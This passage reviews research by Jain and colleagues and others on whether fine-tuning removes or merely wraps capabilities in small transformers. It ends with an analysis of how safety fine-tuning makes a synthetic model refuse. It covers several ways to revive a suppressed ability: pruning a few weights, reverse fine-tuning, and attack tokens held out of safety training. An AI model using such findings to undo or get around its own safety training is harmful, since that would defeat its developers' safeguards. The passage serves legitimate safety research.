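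### Traces of the old program

At a learning rate of 10⁻³, the fine-tuned models kept attending to the *a*'s and did not start attending to the *b*'s. At 10⁻², a model trained without the shortcut attended to the *b*'s, which it must do to count them, but it also still attended to the *a*'s. As the share of strings with the constant difference rose, attention to the *b*'s shrank, and at 100% there was almost none. Jain and colleagues repeated the comparison on three different strings and got the same result.

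They take the remaining attention to the *a*'s as a sign that the model which learned to count *b*'s can probably still count *a*'s. There is some reason to doubt this, because Tracr computes the count from the start token's share of the attention, and that share changes when the head also attends to other letters. If the head attended equally to the start token, two *a*'s and three *b*'s, the share would be 1/6 and the old formula would return 5 instead of 2. The model could then attend to every *a* without having the number of *a*'s available anywhere. A linear probe would help settle this, but they apply probes only to trained models, not to compiled ones.

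Pruning gives more direct evidence, at least for models that took the shortcut. Setting a single weight to zero raised accuracy at counting *a*'s by over 60%, presumably meaning percentage points, since accuracy on strings without the constant difference had been only 4.2% after fine-tuning at 10⁻² and 10.3% at 10⁻³. The gain appeared only after fine-tuning on data with the planted regularity. Judging by the labels on the paper's plots, the weight belonged to the middle block's attention head, which does the counting. If so, the wrapper adjusted the counting step itself rather than adding a separate step after it.

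This result is less surprising in a compiled model than it would be elsewhere, because most of the model's weights were zero before fine-tuning, apart from the noise. If the pruned weight was one of these, setting it to zero nearly restored its value from before fine-tuning. The result still shows that a change to one weight can hide an intact counter, which is about as localised as a wrapper can be. It is weaker evidence that the old ability can return without restoring any of the old weights.

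Reverse fine-tuning, which trains the model to count *a*'s again, also brought the old ability back. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻², it worked even at 10⁻⁴. The baseline, a model that started out counting *b*'s, learned to count *a*'s only at 10⁻² and needed more steps. This is a better control than most trained networks allow, because the two compiled programs can be identical except for one letter. The model that had once counted *a*'s must therefore have retained something specific to that letter.

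It is unclear how completely the ability returned under each mix of strings. The paper's table for this experiment lists accuracies of 96.5% for *a*'s and 100.0% for *b*'s on the same strings, but a model that gives one answer per string can't score that high on both when the two counts differ. The column headings are probably wrong, so the written description and the attention maps are more reliable.

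### Where the old ability did not come back

Reverse fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻³ did not revive the ability to count *a*'s in a model that had been fine-tuned at 10⁻¹, and the attention map did not return to its old pattern. Jain and colleagues conclude that the large learning rate had damaged the original capability. The comparison model supports this reading, since it had never counted *a*'s and also failed to learn to do so at low rates.

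The damage may have depended on the data as well as the learning rate. When all the training strings had the constant difference q, even the model trained at a learning rate of 10⁻¹ kept attending to the *a*'s, and Jain and colleagues count its old capability as still present. It did not always add q, though, since it answered with the number of *a*'s on 35.8% of strings without the difference. The clearest case of lost structure is therefore a large learning rate combined with data that forced the model to count *b*'s.

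A learning rate of 10⁻¹ may be too high to count as fine-tuning, which Jain and colleagues define partly by a learning rate well below the one used in pretraining. A compiled model was never pretrained, so there is no earlier rate to compare with and no clear way to tell. Jain and colleagues labeled rates "large" or "small" based on what is common for SGD in modern networks. Their results show that some learning rate is high enough to destroy a compiled counter, but not how far that rate is above normal practice.

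### Finding the fifth-largest letter

The second program finds the fifth-largest letter in a string without repeats, where *a* counts as the largest letter, *b* as the second largest, and so on. It has two main parts. In the sorting step, located in the first block's attention head, each letter attends to all the letters that outrank it, and the program counts them. In the reading step, located in the third block's attention head, the program outputs the letter with a count of 4. For the letters b, d, a, f, h, m, x, p, q, n, the answer is *h*, because four letters (*a*, *b*, *d* and *f*) outrank it.

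The new task was to find the letter at a different rank, such as the seventh. For the same string this is *n*, which six letters outrank. A programmer would only have to change the 4 to a 6. By the paper's definitions, the sorting step is strongly relevant to the new task, because its counts are enough to find a letter of any rank. The finished answer to the old task is only weakly relevant. It helps if the training strings are built so that the old and new answers are a fixed distance apart in the alphabet.

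The table shows accuracy on the new task for test strings without the regularity.

| Learning rate | No training strings had the regularity | All training strings had it |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 99.3% | 37.8% |
| 10⁻² | 52.6% | 14.4% |
| 10⁻³ | 28.5% | 14.0% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 91.1% | 88.6% |

The lowest learning rate, 10⁻⁴, had been too low for the model to learn to count *b*'s, but it worked well here. According to Jain and colleagues, fine-tuning at this rate changed the reading step and left the sorting step intact, while the three higher rates distorted the sorting step. They attribute the poor performance to this distortion. That explanation fits the results at 10⁻² and 10⁻³, but at 10⁻¹ the model scored 99.3% even though its sorting step was also distorted, so it had presumably found another way to do the task.

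The models trained at 10⁻¹ and 10⁻⁴ without the regularity both mostly gave the right answer, even though internally one had lost most of the old program's structure and the other had reused it.

The right-hand column shows that a model doesn't always use a planted shortcut. At 10⁻⁴, the model scored 88.6% on strings without the shortcut, although every string it had trained on offered it. In the counting experiment, the model scored only 0.2% in the same situation. The difference is probably that here the model already had a nearly complete solution. It only had to read a different rank from a list it had already sorted, which may have been an easier change than shifting every answer by a fixed number of letters.

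The results at the middle rates are also erratic. At 10⁻², accuracy on strings without the regularity was 52.6% when none of the training strings had it, 92.6% when half did, and 11.1% when 90% did. The table gives one figure per setting and no range across repeated runs, so unstable training could explain part of this variation.

### How unusual are compiled models?

An old capability should survive more easily in a compiled model because every variable has its own directions in the residual stream. Fine-tuning can therefore change the output without overwriting the count. Trained transformers probably reuse the same directions for several features, which takes fewer dimensions. In *Tracr*, a compiled model that computes the share of *x*'s in a string uses 14 dimensions, but these can be compressed to 6 with almost no loss of performance.

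Other features should make compiled models more fragile. Tracr multiplies attention scores by 100 by default so that each head attends only to what it has selected. A modest change to the underlying weights could then redirect the attention completely. The models also lack normalisation to control the size of the vectors. These features may partly explain why learning rates of 10⁻² and 10⁻³ wrecked the sorting step, which relies on comparisons between all pairs of letters. It is unclear whether the fragile features or the protective ones matter more, so the compiled results could overstate or understate how easily fine-tuning damages a pretrained capability.

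The compression experiments in *Tracr* also suggest that training can change how a compiled program works without changing its output, even when the training is meant to preserve each step. *Tracr* compressed a model that sorts numbers, and penalised it whenever the output of any layer differed from the original. The compressed model still sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity between its layers and the original ones stayed at about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. The original had a separate dimension for each position that a number could move to, while the compressed model seemed to store the position as a single number.

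It is also uncertain whether trained transformers contain programs like these. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer on a harder counting task, rewarding it both for correct answers and for matching the attention patterns of their RASP solution. It reached 99.9% accuracy with attention patterns close to the intended ones. Without that guidance, the match is less reliable. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that the similarity Weiss and colleagues found between programs and trained models varied by task and was only partial for reversing a string.

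*Tracr* recommends treating tests on compiled models as a minimum bar, because compiled models will always be simpler than trained ones. Compiled models also have no training history, which limits what they can show about fine-tuning. A compiled model either contains a *b* counter or it doesn't, but a pretrained model's training data may have included the task many times or only once, and the model may have learned it well, badly or not at all.

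## What does fine-tuning do to a capability learned from data?

To study the effect of a model's training history, Jain and colleagues pretrained small transformers on artificial text and then fine-tuned them to count a particular letter. Some models had often been trained to count that letter during pretraining, and others rarely had. The results depended on this earlier training, on whether the fine-tuning data contained a shortcut, and on the learning rate. The pretrained ability remained fully usable in some settings and disappeared from the output in others.

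### A grammar that generates text

The text comes from a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG). It has terminal symbols, which are the letters of the finished string, and nonterminal symbols, which are placeholders that rules replace with other symbols. One placeholder, the root, is the starting point. Here is a small example in which every placeholder has two rules, each with a probability of one half:

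- S → X Y, or S → Y X Y
- X → a b, or X → b c a
- Y → c a, or Y → b b c

Generating a string starts with the root S, where a coin toss chooses a rule. For example, the first toss might give Y X Y. Each of the three placeholders then gets its own toss. If the first Y becomes "c a", X becomes "a b" and the last Y becomes "b b c", the string is c a a b b b c. Its probability is (1/2)⁴, or 1/16, because four coin tosses produced it. This grammar can generate 12 strings.

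Working backwards is harder because a reader has to look at the surrounding letters to tell how to divide "b c a". In "b c a c a" it is a complete X, but in "a b c a" the "b" belongs to an X and "c a" is a Y.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, built much larger grammars in the same way to study how transformers learn structured text. Their main grammars have seven levels of symbols and rules that replace one symbol with two or three, so a string can be up to 729 letters long. The hardest grammar probably allows more than 10⁸⁰ strings, yet a random string has almost no chance of being one of them. Allen-Zhu and Li chose grammars because a known algorithm can parse them, so they could compare the model's internal workings with that algorithm.

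Their models, the size of the smallest GPT-2, learned to complete strings according to the rules most of the time. Linear probes could also recover almost perfectly which placeholders the letters had come from, even though the training text contained only finished strings. Transformers can therefore learn hidden structure in a form that a linear layer can read, as the definition of a capability requires. However, Allen-Zhu and Li chose grammars with a clean layered structure and do not claim that the result covers all grammars.

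### Five tasks

Jain and colleagues adapted these rules to generate strings of *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s. From each string they cut a random stretch of 250 letters, to avoid favouring letters that tend to come at the beginning. In front of it they put a task token, which names the kind of task, and an operand token, which names the letter to perform it on. After the string came a marker requesting the answer, and then the answer itself. Pretraining covered five kinds of task:

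- count a letter among the last 40 positions
- count a pair of letters, such as *aa*, among the last 40 positions
- give the position of a letter's sixth occurrence, measured from the end
- do the same for a pair of letters
- name the letter 40 places from the end

The grammar makes the text less random, but none of these tasks requires knowing its rules. The experiments therefore test only whether the ability to count and locate letters survives fine-tuning.

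The team pretrained a minGPT, a compact version of the GPT design, for up to 200,000 steps to predict every next token in freshly generated strings. They then fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps on a single task, counting *b*'s. In some or all of the fine-tuning strings, they introduced the familiar shortcut by adding *b*'s until there was exactly one more *b* than *a*.

Unlike the compiled counter, this model reads an instruction, so someone can still ask it to count *a*'s after fine-tuning. A model could in principle answer both kinds of request correctly, and a collapse in counting *a*'s therefore needs an explanation.

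The paper labels its learning rates inconsistently. The main text defines a "medium" rate as a tenth of the average pretraining rate and a "small" one as a hundredth. The appendix gives a pretraining rate of 10⁻³ but lists medium as 10⁻⁵ and small as 10⁻⁶, and labels 10⁻⁴, a tenth of the pretraining rate, "large". Even using the average over the pretraining schedule, which is roughly half the peak, medium would be about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The accuracy tables are unaffected because they list the rates as numbers. Where the main text gives only a label, the true rate could be about ten times the appendix's value.

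### Practice and shortcuts

The table shows accuracy, in per cent, after 200,000 steps of pretraining and 10,000 steps of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The first column gives the sampling prior of *b*, which is how often *b* was the operand in pretraining. The second gives the share of fine-tuning strings that contain the planted regularity, one extra *b*.

| Prior of *b* | Strings with regularity | Counting *b*'s, regularity present | Counting *b*'s, regularity absent | Counting *a*'s, regularity absent |
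|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 79.7 | 99.8 | 10.2 |
| 0.1% | 80% | 99.7 | 85.7 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 100 | 0 | 17.5 |
| 10% | 0% | 87.3 | 99.9 | 85.3 |
| 10% | 80% | 100 | 99.4 | 34.6 |
| 10% | 100% | 100 | 3.6 | 13.5 |
| 30% | 0% | 95.4 | 100 | 97.5 |
| 30% | 80% | 100 | 100 | 87.4 |
| 30% | 100% | 100 | 19.6 | 41.2 |

Counting single letters was one of five kinds of task, so with a prior of 0.1%, only about one pretraining string in 5,000 involved counting *b*'s. The model trained on these strings counted *b*'s correctly 27.1% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning only on strings with the regularity, its accuracy was 100% on strings with the regularity and 0% on strings without it, as expected if it had learned only the shortcut.

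The pretrained model also learned the shortcut quickly, reaching 99.9% accuracy on strings with the regularity by 1,000 steps. Without a shortcut to learn, the same model counted *b*'s correctly on only 39.8% of ordinary strings by then, and took longer to reach 99.8%. Adjusting an existing answer was evidently easier than building a new counter.

But fine-tuning did build a new capability in a model with only 50,000 steps of pretraining. The model started at 5.2% on *b*'s and also reached 99.8% at this learning rate. Jain and colleagues write in their abstract that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities", but this claim is about existing abilities and doesn't imply that fine-tuning cannot add new ones.

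At the other extreme, the model with a prior of 30% could already count both letters almost perfectly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning without the regularity hardly changed it, leaving its accuracy at 100% for *b*'s and 97.5% for *a*'s.

More surprisingly, being able to count *b*'s did not protect a model from the shortcut. When all the fine-tuning strings had the regularity, the model with a 30% prior fell from 99.9% to 90.1% accuracy on ordinary strings after 1,000 steps, and to 19.6% after 10,000, even though it was being fine-tuned to count *b*'s. One possible reason is that its *b* counter was slightly less reliable on the altered strings. Even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning without the regularity, it was right on only 95.4% of them. The shortcut could remove that error, and using it caused no new errors on the fine-tuning data.

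Counterexamples prevented this. When a fifth of the strings lacked the regularity, the same model kept 100% accuracy on ordinary strings. Jain and colleagues conclude that a high enough prior leads a model to avoid the shortcut, but only when the regularity in the data is imperfect. In their tables, no prior fully protected a model when the regularity was perfect.

The prior seems to matter only through what it allows the model to learn. With a prior of 10%, a model counted *b*'s with 99.9% accuracy after 200,000 pretraining steps, but with only 15.8% after 50,000. After fine-tuning without the regularity, the 200,000-step model counted *a*'s with 85.3% accuracy and the other with 10.9%. Although both models were pretrained on the same mix of data, the 50,000-step model behaved much like one whose data had rarely included the task.

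### The effect of the learning rate

The next table gives accuracy on ordinary strings for three learning rates, first for *b*'s and then for *a*'s. Here "rare" means a prior of 0.1% for *b* and "common" means 30%.

| Learning rate | *b* rare, no regularity | *b* common, no regularity | *b* common, regularity in all strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 / 9.5 | 100 / 14.7 | 16.0 / 19.0 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 99.8 / 10.2 | 100 / 97.5 | 19.6 / 41.2 |
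| 10⁻⁶ | 51.8 / 29.0 | 99.8 / 99.9 | 73.9 / 97.6 |

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, models that could already count *b*'s kept almost all of their ability to count *a*'s, but a model that could not already count *b*'s only half learned to. At 10⁻⁴, even the model that needed no new ability mostly stopped counting *a*'s correctly.

A low learning rate can also make a model rely more on shortcuts. When a model that had rarely practised counting *b*'s was fine-tuned on strings of which 80% had the regularity, its accuracy on ordinary strings was 99.8% at a rate of 10⁻⁴, 85.7% at 10⁻⁵ and 8.9% at 10⁻⁶. The counterexamples were the same at all three rates. At the lowest rate, the model apparently had enough training to adopt the shortcut but not enough to replace it. The compiled counter showed a similar tendency.

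The pattern is not perfectly consistent. At 10⁻⁴ without the regularity, the model with a 10% prior still counted *a*'s correctly 92.6% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the model with a 30% prior, even though more practice should have helped, if anything. The tables give a single number for each setting, so this could be chance variation between runs.

### Finding a letter's sixth occurrence

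Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second task. The model had learned in pretraining to give the position of the sixth *a*, and they fine-tuned it to give the position of the sixth *b*. The planted regularity was that the two positions were always the same distance apart.

The results at 10⁻⁵ were broadly similar. When *b* had been rare and every string had the regularity, the model scored 100% on strings with the regularity and 3.7% on strings without it. When *b* had been common and there was no regularity, it found the sixth *b* in 99.9% of strings and the sixth *a* in 95.8%. Full regularity did less damage than it had in counting. The model that could already do the task still found the sixth *b* in 51.8% of ordinary strings and the sixth *a* in 87.7%.

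This task also helps explain why the models stopped counting *a*'s. Fine-tuning used only the operand token for *b*, so the model could safely ignore that token and always give the answer for *b*. In counting, such a model would still be right about *a*'s whenever the two counts matched. If 40 letters were drawn evenly from *a*, *b* and *c*, the counts would match about 8% of the time, which is close to the 10% that several of the fine-tuned models scored. On strings with exactly one extra *b*, where the counts never match, the rare-*b* model fine-tuned without the regularity scored only 4.6% on *a*'s.

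The sixth *a* and the sixth *b* can never be in the same place, so a model that always answers for *b* should score zero on *a*'s. After fine-tuning at 10⁻⁴ without the regularity, the three models scored 0.0%, 0.0% and 4.5%. This is indirect evidence, since a model that lost the *a* task in another way could also score zero, but it suggests that much of the apparent loss came from the models no longer distinguishing between the two requests. That would also fit the finding that other task tokens with the same meaning can bring back the old count.

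### Looking inside the fine-tuned models

Jain and colleagues pruned models that had rarely been trained to count *b*'s and were then fine-tuned at a small learning rate. Setting 5 to 15 neurons to zero restored accuracy on *a*'s and lowered accuracy on *b*'s.

How often pruning revealed a wrapper depended on the learning rate. In the appendix, where "large" means 10⁻⁴, it did so at that rate only if all the fine-tuning strings had the regularity. At 10⁻⁵, a smaller share was enough, but some strings still had to have it. At 10⁻⁶, a wrapper appeared for every mix of data, including one in which no strings had the regularity. The wrapper in that mix cannot be the "add one" adjustment. It may make the model ignore the operand token, although the pruning results alone do not show what the removed neurons did.

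In models that had practised *b*, pruning after fine-tuning at 10⁻⁴ without the regularity often partly restored the ability to count *a*'s. Jain and colleagues call the pruned part an "inhibitor", because it seems to block an old ability without reusing it for the new task. They saw this mainly after the longest pretraining. The inhibitor is arguably a better analogy for safety training than the shortcut, since a model can refuse without first computing the harmful answer. But it is weaker evidence, because the recovery was only partial.

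The linear probe results mostly matched the pruning results. In most settings, a probe could recover the number of *a*'s from the fine-tuned model about as well as from the pretrained one, and its accuracy rose similarly from block to block. In the main text, accuracy dropped only in models for which *b* had been rare, and only at the higher of the two learning rates. The appendix also reports damage at 10⁻⁴, again mostly in models for which *b* had been rare.

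Probes also recovered the number of *a*'s more accurately when more of the fine-tuning strings had the regularity, even though this data did the most harm to the model's behaviour. The wrapper account predicts this, because the shortcut works only if the model keeps counting *a*'s. A model that learns to count *b*'s directly does not depend on the old count, and training may gradually overwrite it.

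The main comparison for these probes is with the pretrained model rather than a network that had never counted *a*'s, so it is unclear how much of a high probe score is due to a counter that survived fine-tuning.

### How fast does the old count return?

Jain and colleagues then retrained the fine-tuned models to count *a*'s. If *b* had been common in pretraining, the old ability returned in 100 to 1,000 steps. If *b* had been rare, it took about 3,000 steps, compared with about 4,500 for the baseline that started out counting *b*'s.

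The first gap is large, with the old ability returning at least 4.5 times faster than the baseline learned it. In the appendix's version of the experiment, the first fine-tuning used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and reduced accuracy on *a*'s to 12–24% for models with a 30% prior. Retraining still restored it, even at a small learning rate, so the ability didn't return just because it had never disappeared from the model's output.

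The second gap is modest, and the fine-tuned model's broader pretraining could explain it even if no counter for *a*'s survived. Jain and colleagues call the revival in this case only "slightly slower" than in the others, but it took 3,000 steps, which is closer to the baseline than to 1,000.

For comparison, their accuracy tables show how fast a fully pretrained model learns to count a letter it has hardly practised. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the accuracy of the model with a prior of 0.1% on *b*'s rose from 27.1% to 99.4% in 1,000 steps. At 10⁻⁵ it reached 39.8% in the same number of steps, and at 10⁻⁶ only 51.8% after 10,000. Step counts therefore mean little without the learning rate, since recovering a capability within 1,000 steps would be unremarkable at 10⁻⁴ but striking at 10⁻⁶.

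This makes the case with rare *b*'s look somewhat stronger than it does from the comparison of 3,000 with 4,500 alone. Revival worked at both rates, but the baseline reached perfect accuracy only at the higher one. If revival took roughly 3,000 steps at 10⁻⁶, something specific to counting *a*'s had probably survived.

What remained after fine-tuning also depended on the data. Among models for which *b* had been rare, those whose fine-tuning strings contained the regularity relearned to count *a*'s faster than those that had to learn to actually count *b*'s. This is consistent with the probe results.

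### Trying to remove the ability with wrong answers

In the experiments described so far, fine-tuning taught the model a new task, and the model got worse at the old one as a side effect. Jain and colleagues also tried to remove the old ability on purpose. They gave the model strings with an instruction to count the *a*'s, trained it to answer with the number of *b*'s, and then retrained it on the correct answers.

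Training the model to give wrong answers removed the ability no more thoroughly than training it on something else. The ability returned about as fast as it had after ordinary fine-tuning, and faster than a new network or the baseline that had learned *b*'s first could learn it. Probes could still recover the number of *a*'s in most settings, with the same exception as before.

The test is less demanding than it sounds because the wrong answers in the paper's "randFT" method were correct answers to a different question, not random ones. A model that could already count *b*'s only had to treat one operand token like the other, and did not need to dismantle its *a* counter. Truly random answers would rule out this substitution, but a model could respond to them by ignoring the string and guessing, which might also leave the counter in place. More generally, training on outputs penalises a model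 for what it answers, and there are usually many ways to change an answer without erasing the computation that produced it.

### Keeping some of the old data

Developers often mix some pretraining data into fine-tuning to reduce forgetting. Jain and colleagues tried mixes with 50%, 10% and 0.1% pretraining data. The models learned to count *b*'s about equally well with all three.

The share of old data mattered more for the old task, at least when *b* had been rare in pretraining. In that case, accuracy on *a*'s fell further when the model saw fewer old examples. When *b* had been common, the share made little difference. We would expect this if the danger is that the model stops using the operand token, because even occasional requests for *a*'s penalise a model that always answers for *b*. A model that has learned to tell the two requests apart depends less on those examples.

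### Does the order of pretraining matter?

A sampling prior describes how often a task appears in training, but not when. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) varied the timing. They trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a short string. No token indicated which task applied, so the model had to infer it from four solved examples. For one group of models, the two tasks were equally common throughout training. For the other, one task made up 90% of the data at first, and its share gradually fell to 50%.

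The team then fine-tuned the models to refuse one task and continue doing the other, which made up 10% of the fine-tuning data. Models from the even schedule often refused the wrong task early in fine-tuning, while those from the uneven schedule rarely did. The comparison included only models that had mastered both tasks before fine-tuning, which were 22 of the 100 from the even schedule and all 100 from the uneven one.

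The difference seems to come from how the models had organised the two tasks. Bruijns and colleagues replaced the output of the second attention layer with its average. In the unevenly trained models, accuracy at copying the first symbol fell to 2.06%, while accuracy at copying the last stayed at 99.1%. In the evenly trained models, accuracy fell on both tasks, to 51.9% and 42.9%. Those models used the same layer for both tasks, so a change aimed at one could easily affect the other.

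Bruijns and colleagues found that refusal worked through the same components that had performed the original tasks, rather than through a change to the final readout alone. This complicates the idea that fine-tuning adds a wrapper on top of an untouched ability. But their network had only two layers, which leaves little room for a separate late stage, so the result may not carry over to deeper models. It also doesn't show that the copying ability was gone.

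The benefit of an uneven schedule is consistent with the grammar experiments, even though models rarely trained on *b* suffered most in those experiments. The uneven schedule ended with equal shares, and its models learned both tasks, whereas a grammar model with a prior of 0.1% never properly learned to count *b*'s. Together, the experiments suggest that fine-tuning can change one ability without disturbing another if pretraining has taught both and the model has learned to keep them apart.

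## How does safety fine-tuning make a synthetic model refuse?

A model that learns to refuse harmful requests should still answer harmless ones that call for the same skills, so it can't treat every input the same way, as a model that learns to count *b*'s instead of *a*'s can. Jain and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to refuse some artificial requests and answer others, then measured how this changed the weights and the internal vectors. They found that the weight update responds mainly to unsafe requests and writes into directions that the old weights hardly used.

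### Requests built from two parts

Each request combines operators with an operand, much as "design a bomb" combines a verb with an object. The operators are two task tokens from a set of 12, each of which stands for a one-to-one mapping over the symbols in the vocabulary. The operand is a string of 15 to 25 tokens from a PCFG. The model has to apply both mappings to the operand, one after the other.

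Suppose one mapping turns p into q, q into r and r into p, and the other swaps p and q. For the operand "p r q", the first mapping gives "q p r" and the second turns that into "p q r", which is the correct answer.

A model could learn such a task as one fixed replacement table per token and ignore the rest of the string. To prevent this, Jain and colleagues pretrained on four grammars and let the same task token stand for different mappings in different grammars, so the model had to infer the grammar from the surrounding tokens. Safety fine-tuning used only one of the four grammars.

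Whether a request is safe depends on the combination. Jain and colleagues divided the placeholders at the third level of the grammar into two groups, so that every operand comes from either the "safe-dominant" or the "unsafe-dominant" group. They kept two task tokens out of safety fine-tuning for later use in attacks. The other ten fall into three classes:

| Number of task tokens | With a safe-dominant operand | With an unsafe-dominant operand |
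|---|---|---|
| 2 | Safe | Safe |
| 6 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

For the six operators in the middle row, as with "design", the model can't tell from the operator alone whether to refuse. A request counts as unsafe if both of its task tokens are unsafe for its operand, and as safe if both are safe.

The model refuses by outputting a special null token in every position of the answer. Jain and colleagues chose a single token because the refusals of real language models vary little.

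The network is about the size of the one that counted letters. It was trained for 100,000 steps at a peak learning rate of 10⁻³, which took just over eight hours on one graphics card. Training shifted gradually from predicting the strings to predicting the answers, replacing separate stages of pretraining and instruction tuning (which teaches a language model to follow requests). Safety fine-tuning then ran for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵.

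### Three ways to train a refusal

Jain and colleagues compared three training methods. All of them use a preferred answer y⁺, and two also use a dispreferred answer y⁻. For an unsafe request, y⁺ is the string of null tokens and y⁻ is the correct result of the mappings. For a safe request, the two are swapped. Let ℓ(y) be the model's error on an answer y, defined as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives y.

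**Supervised safety fine-tuning (SSFT)** trains only on the preferred answer:

minimise ℓ(y⁺)

**Unlearning** also pushes up the error on the dispreferred answer, with a weight γ:

minimise ℓ(y⁺) − γ · ℓ(y⁻)

**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** compares the model with a frozen copy from before safety fine-tuning, whose error is ℓ_old:

maximise log σ( β · [ℓ_old(y⁺) − ℓ(y⁺)] − γ · [ℓ_old(y⁻) − ℓ(y⁻)] )

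The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first bracket is how far the error on the preferred answer has fallen since fine-tuning began, and the second is the same for the dispreferred answer. The objective improves when the first grows or the second shrinks. The original DPO gives both brackets the same weight. Here γ was at most a tenth of β, so lowering the probability of the dispreferred answer counted for much less than raising the probability of the preferred one.

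SSFT rewards only making refusal more likely, while unlearning also rewards making the correct answer to an unsafe request less likely, even when refusal is already likely. Suppose a model gives the refusal a probability of 0.90 and the correct answer a probability of 0.05, so the two errors are about 0.11 and 3.00. If training lowers the correct answer's probability to 0.01 and leaves the refusal at 0.90, the SSFT objective stays at 0.11, but the unlearning objective with γ = 0.1 improves from about −0.19 to −0.36. The name "unlearning" describes the method's aim and does not imply that the model has lost the ability to answer.

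Jain and colleagues tuned β and γ so that all the models scored close to 100% at both answering and refusing. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Method | Learning rate | Safe requests: correct answer | Unsafe requests: null tokens | Unsafe requests: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSFT | 10⁻⁴ | 99.9 | 99.8 | 51.6 |
| SSFT | 10⁻⁵ | 99.7 | 100.0 | 72.8 |
| DPO | 10⁻⁴ | 98.6 | 99.6 | 11.8 |
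| DPO | 10⁻⁵ | 98.7 | 100.0 | 40.7 |
| Unlearning | 10⁻⁴ | 99.8 | 99.9 | 5.0 |
| Unlearning | 10⁻⁵ | 99.7 | 99.9 | 31.2 |

The scores in the last two columns add up to more than 100% in each row, even though no position in an answer can hold both the null token and the correct symbol. The paper doesn't explain this. Each score probably measures how well the model predicts the next token of an answer when given the earlier tokens of that answer, as in training. If so, the last column shows how often the model continues a correct answer to an unsafe request when given the start of that answer.

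This reading would also explain the differences between the methods. SSFT includes no half-finished answers to unsafe requests, so it doesn't train the model to break one off. DPO and unlearning include such answers, as y⁻, and make their continuation less likely. If this reading is right, SSFT mostly taught the model not to start answering, and its earlier ability to answer was still easily accessible.

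### How to read a weight matrix

To see what safety fine-tuning adds, Jain and colleagues looked at the MLP layers, mainly those of the last two blocks. The first matrix of each MLP, W, takes a vector of 192 numbers from the residual stream and turns it into 768 numbers. The safety update is the difference between the matrix after and before safety fine-tuning:

ΔW = W_new − W_old

For an input vector a, the fine-tuned layer computes W_old·a + ΔW·a, the old output plus an added term. The effect of the added term depends on which inputs produce it and which directions it points in.

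A smaller pair of matrices, which turn two numbers into three, is enough to show the ideas:

```
          3  0              0  0
W_old  =  0  1      ΔW  =   0  0
          0  0              0  2
```

The old matrix turns (x₁, x₂) into (3x₁, x₂, 0), and the update turns it into (0, 0, 2x₂).

Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into simple steps. Each step takes the input's component along a direction v, multiplies it by a number σ, and writes the result along an output direction u. The vectors v and u are the right and left singular vectors, and σ is the singular value (not the function σ in DPO). The old matrix in the example has two steps. One multiplies the first input coordinate by 3 and writes the result to the first output coordinate. The other copies the second input coordinate to the second output coordinate. The update has a single step, which doubles the second input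 coordinate and writes the result to the third output coordinate.

The singular vectors define four spaces:

- The **row space** contains the input directions that a matrix responds to. For ΔW, this is the second input coordinate.
- The **null space** contains the inputs that a matrix turns into zero. For ΔW, these are all inputs of the form (x₁, 0). For W_old, there are none apart from zero itself.
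- The **column space** contains all the outputs that a matrix can produce. For W_old, these are the vectors whose third coordinate is zero.
- The **left null space** contains the output directions at right angles to all of those. For W_old, this is the third output coordinate.

Let (1, 0) be a safe input and (0, 1) an unsafe one. The safe input's output stays (3, 0, 0) because the update adds nothing to it. For the unsafe input, the old matrix gives (0, 1, 0) and the update adds (0, 0, 2), so the output is (0, 1, 2). The second coordinate still holds the old result. The third coordinate was always zero before fine-tuning, so later layers can use it as a signal to refuse.

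Trained matrices rarely have singular values of exactly zero, so Jain and colleagues counted only the leading directions as a matrix's column space. They kept the smallest set of these that accounts for 99% of the sum of the squared singular values.

### Safe and unsafe inputs move apart

Jain and colleagues started with the vectors inside the MLP, after its nonlinear function. They averaged these over positions, beginning with the last token of the operand, and computed one mean vector for safe requests, μ_safe, and another for unsafe requests, μ_unsafe. For each request x with the average vector a(x), they then calculated

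τ(x) = ‖a(x) − μ_unsafe‖ − ‖a(x) − μ_safe‖

where ‖·‖ is ordinary distance. A request at a distance of 5 from the unsafe mean and 2 from the safe mean has a τ of 3. Positive values mean that a request lies closer to the safe mean, and negative ones that it lies closer to the unsafe mean.

After safety fine-tuning, τ was positive on average for safe requests and negative for unsafe ones, especially in the deeper blocks. The gap was larger for DPO and unlearning than for SSFT, and it also grew with the higher learning rate.

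τ uses the labels to compute the two means, so it would show some gap between any two groups of inputs that differ on average. Jain and colleagues therefore also ran k-means, which sorts vectors into groups without using labels. In the later blocks, its two groups matched the safe and unsafe requests. The Fisher criterion, which divides the variation between groups by the variation within them, also rose with safety fine-tuning.

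Separate clusters do little to show whether the old ability survived. If a model outputs null tokens for one group of inputs and varied answers for the other, its internal vectors for the two groups must differ by the last block. The two clusters would therefore appear even if fine-tuning had removed the model's ability to answer unsafe requests.

The shape of the clusters is more informative. A cluster's covariance matrix records how the coordinates of its vectors vary together. The matrix's singular values give the variance along perpendicular directions, and their sum is the total variance. In the sixth block after DPO at 10⁻⁴, one direction accounted for about 62% of the total variance among unsafe requests, compared with 12% among safe ones. This share grew during training for the unsafe requests, while the spread of the safe requests hardly changed.

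The unsafe requests still differed from each other, but mostly in one quantity. This quantity may be how strongly a request triggers the refusal, although a covariance matrix cannot confirm this.

### Where the update writes

Jain and colleagues then checked whether ΔW writes to directions that the old weights could already produce. For each left singular vector u of ΔW, they plotted sin θ, where θ is the angle between u and the column space of W_old. This value is 0 if W_old could already write in the direction of u, and 1 if u lies entirely in the left null space of W_old.

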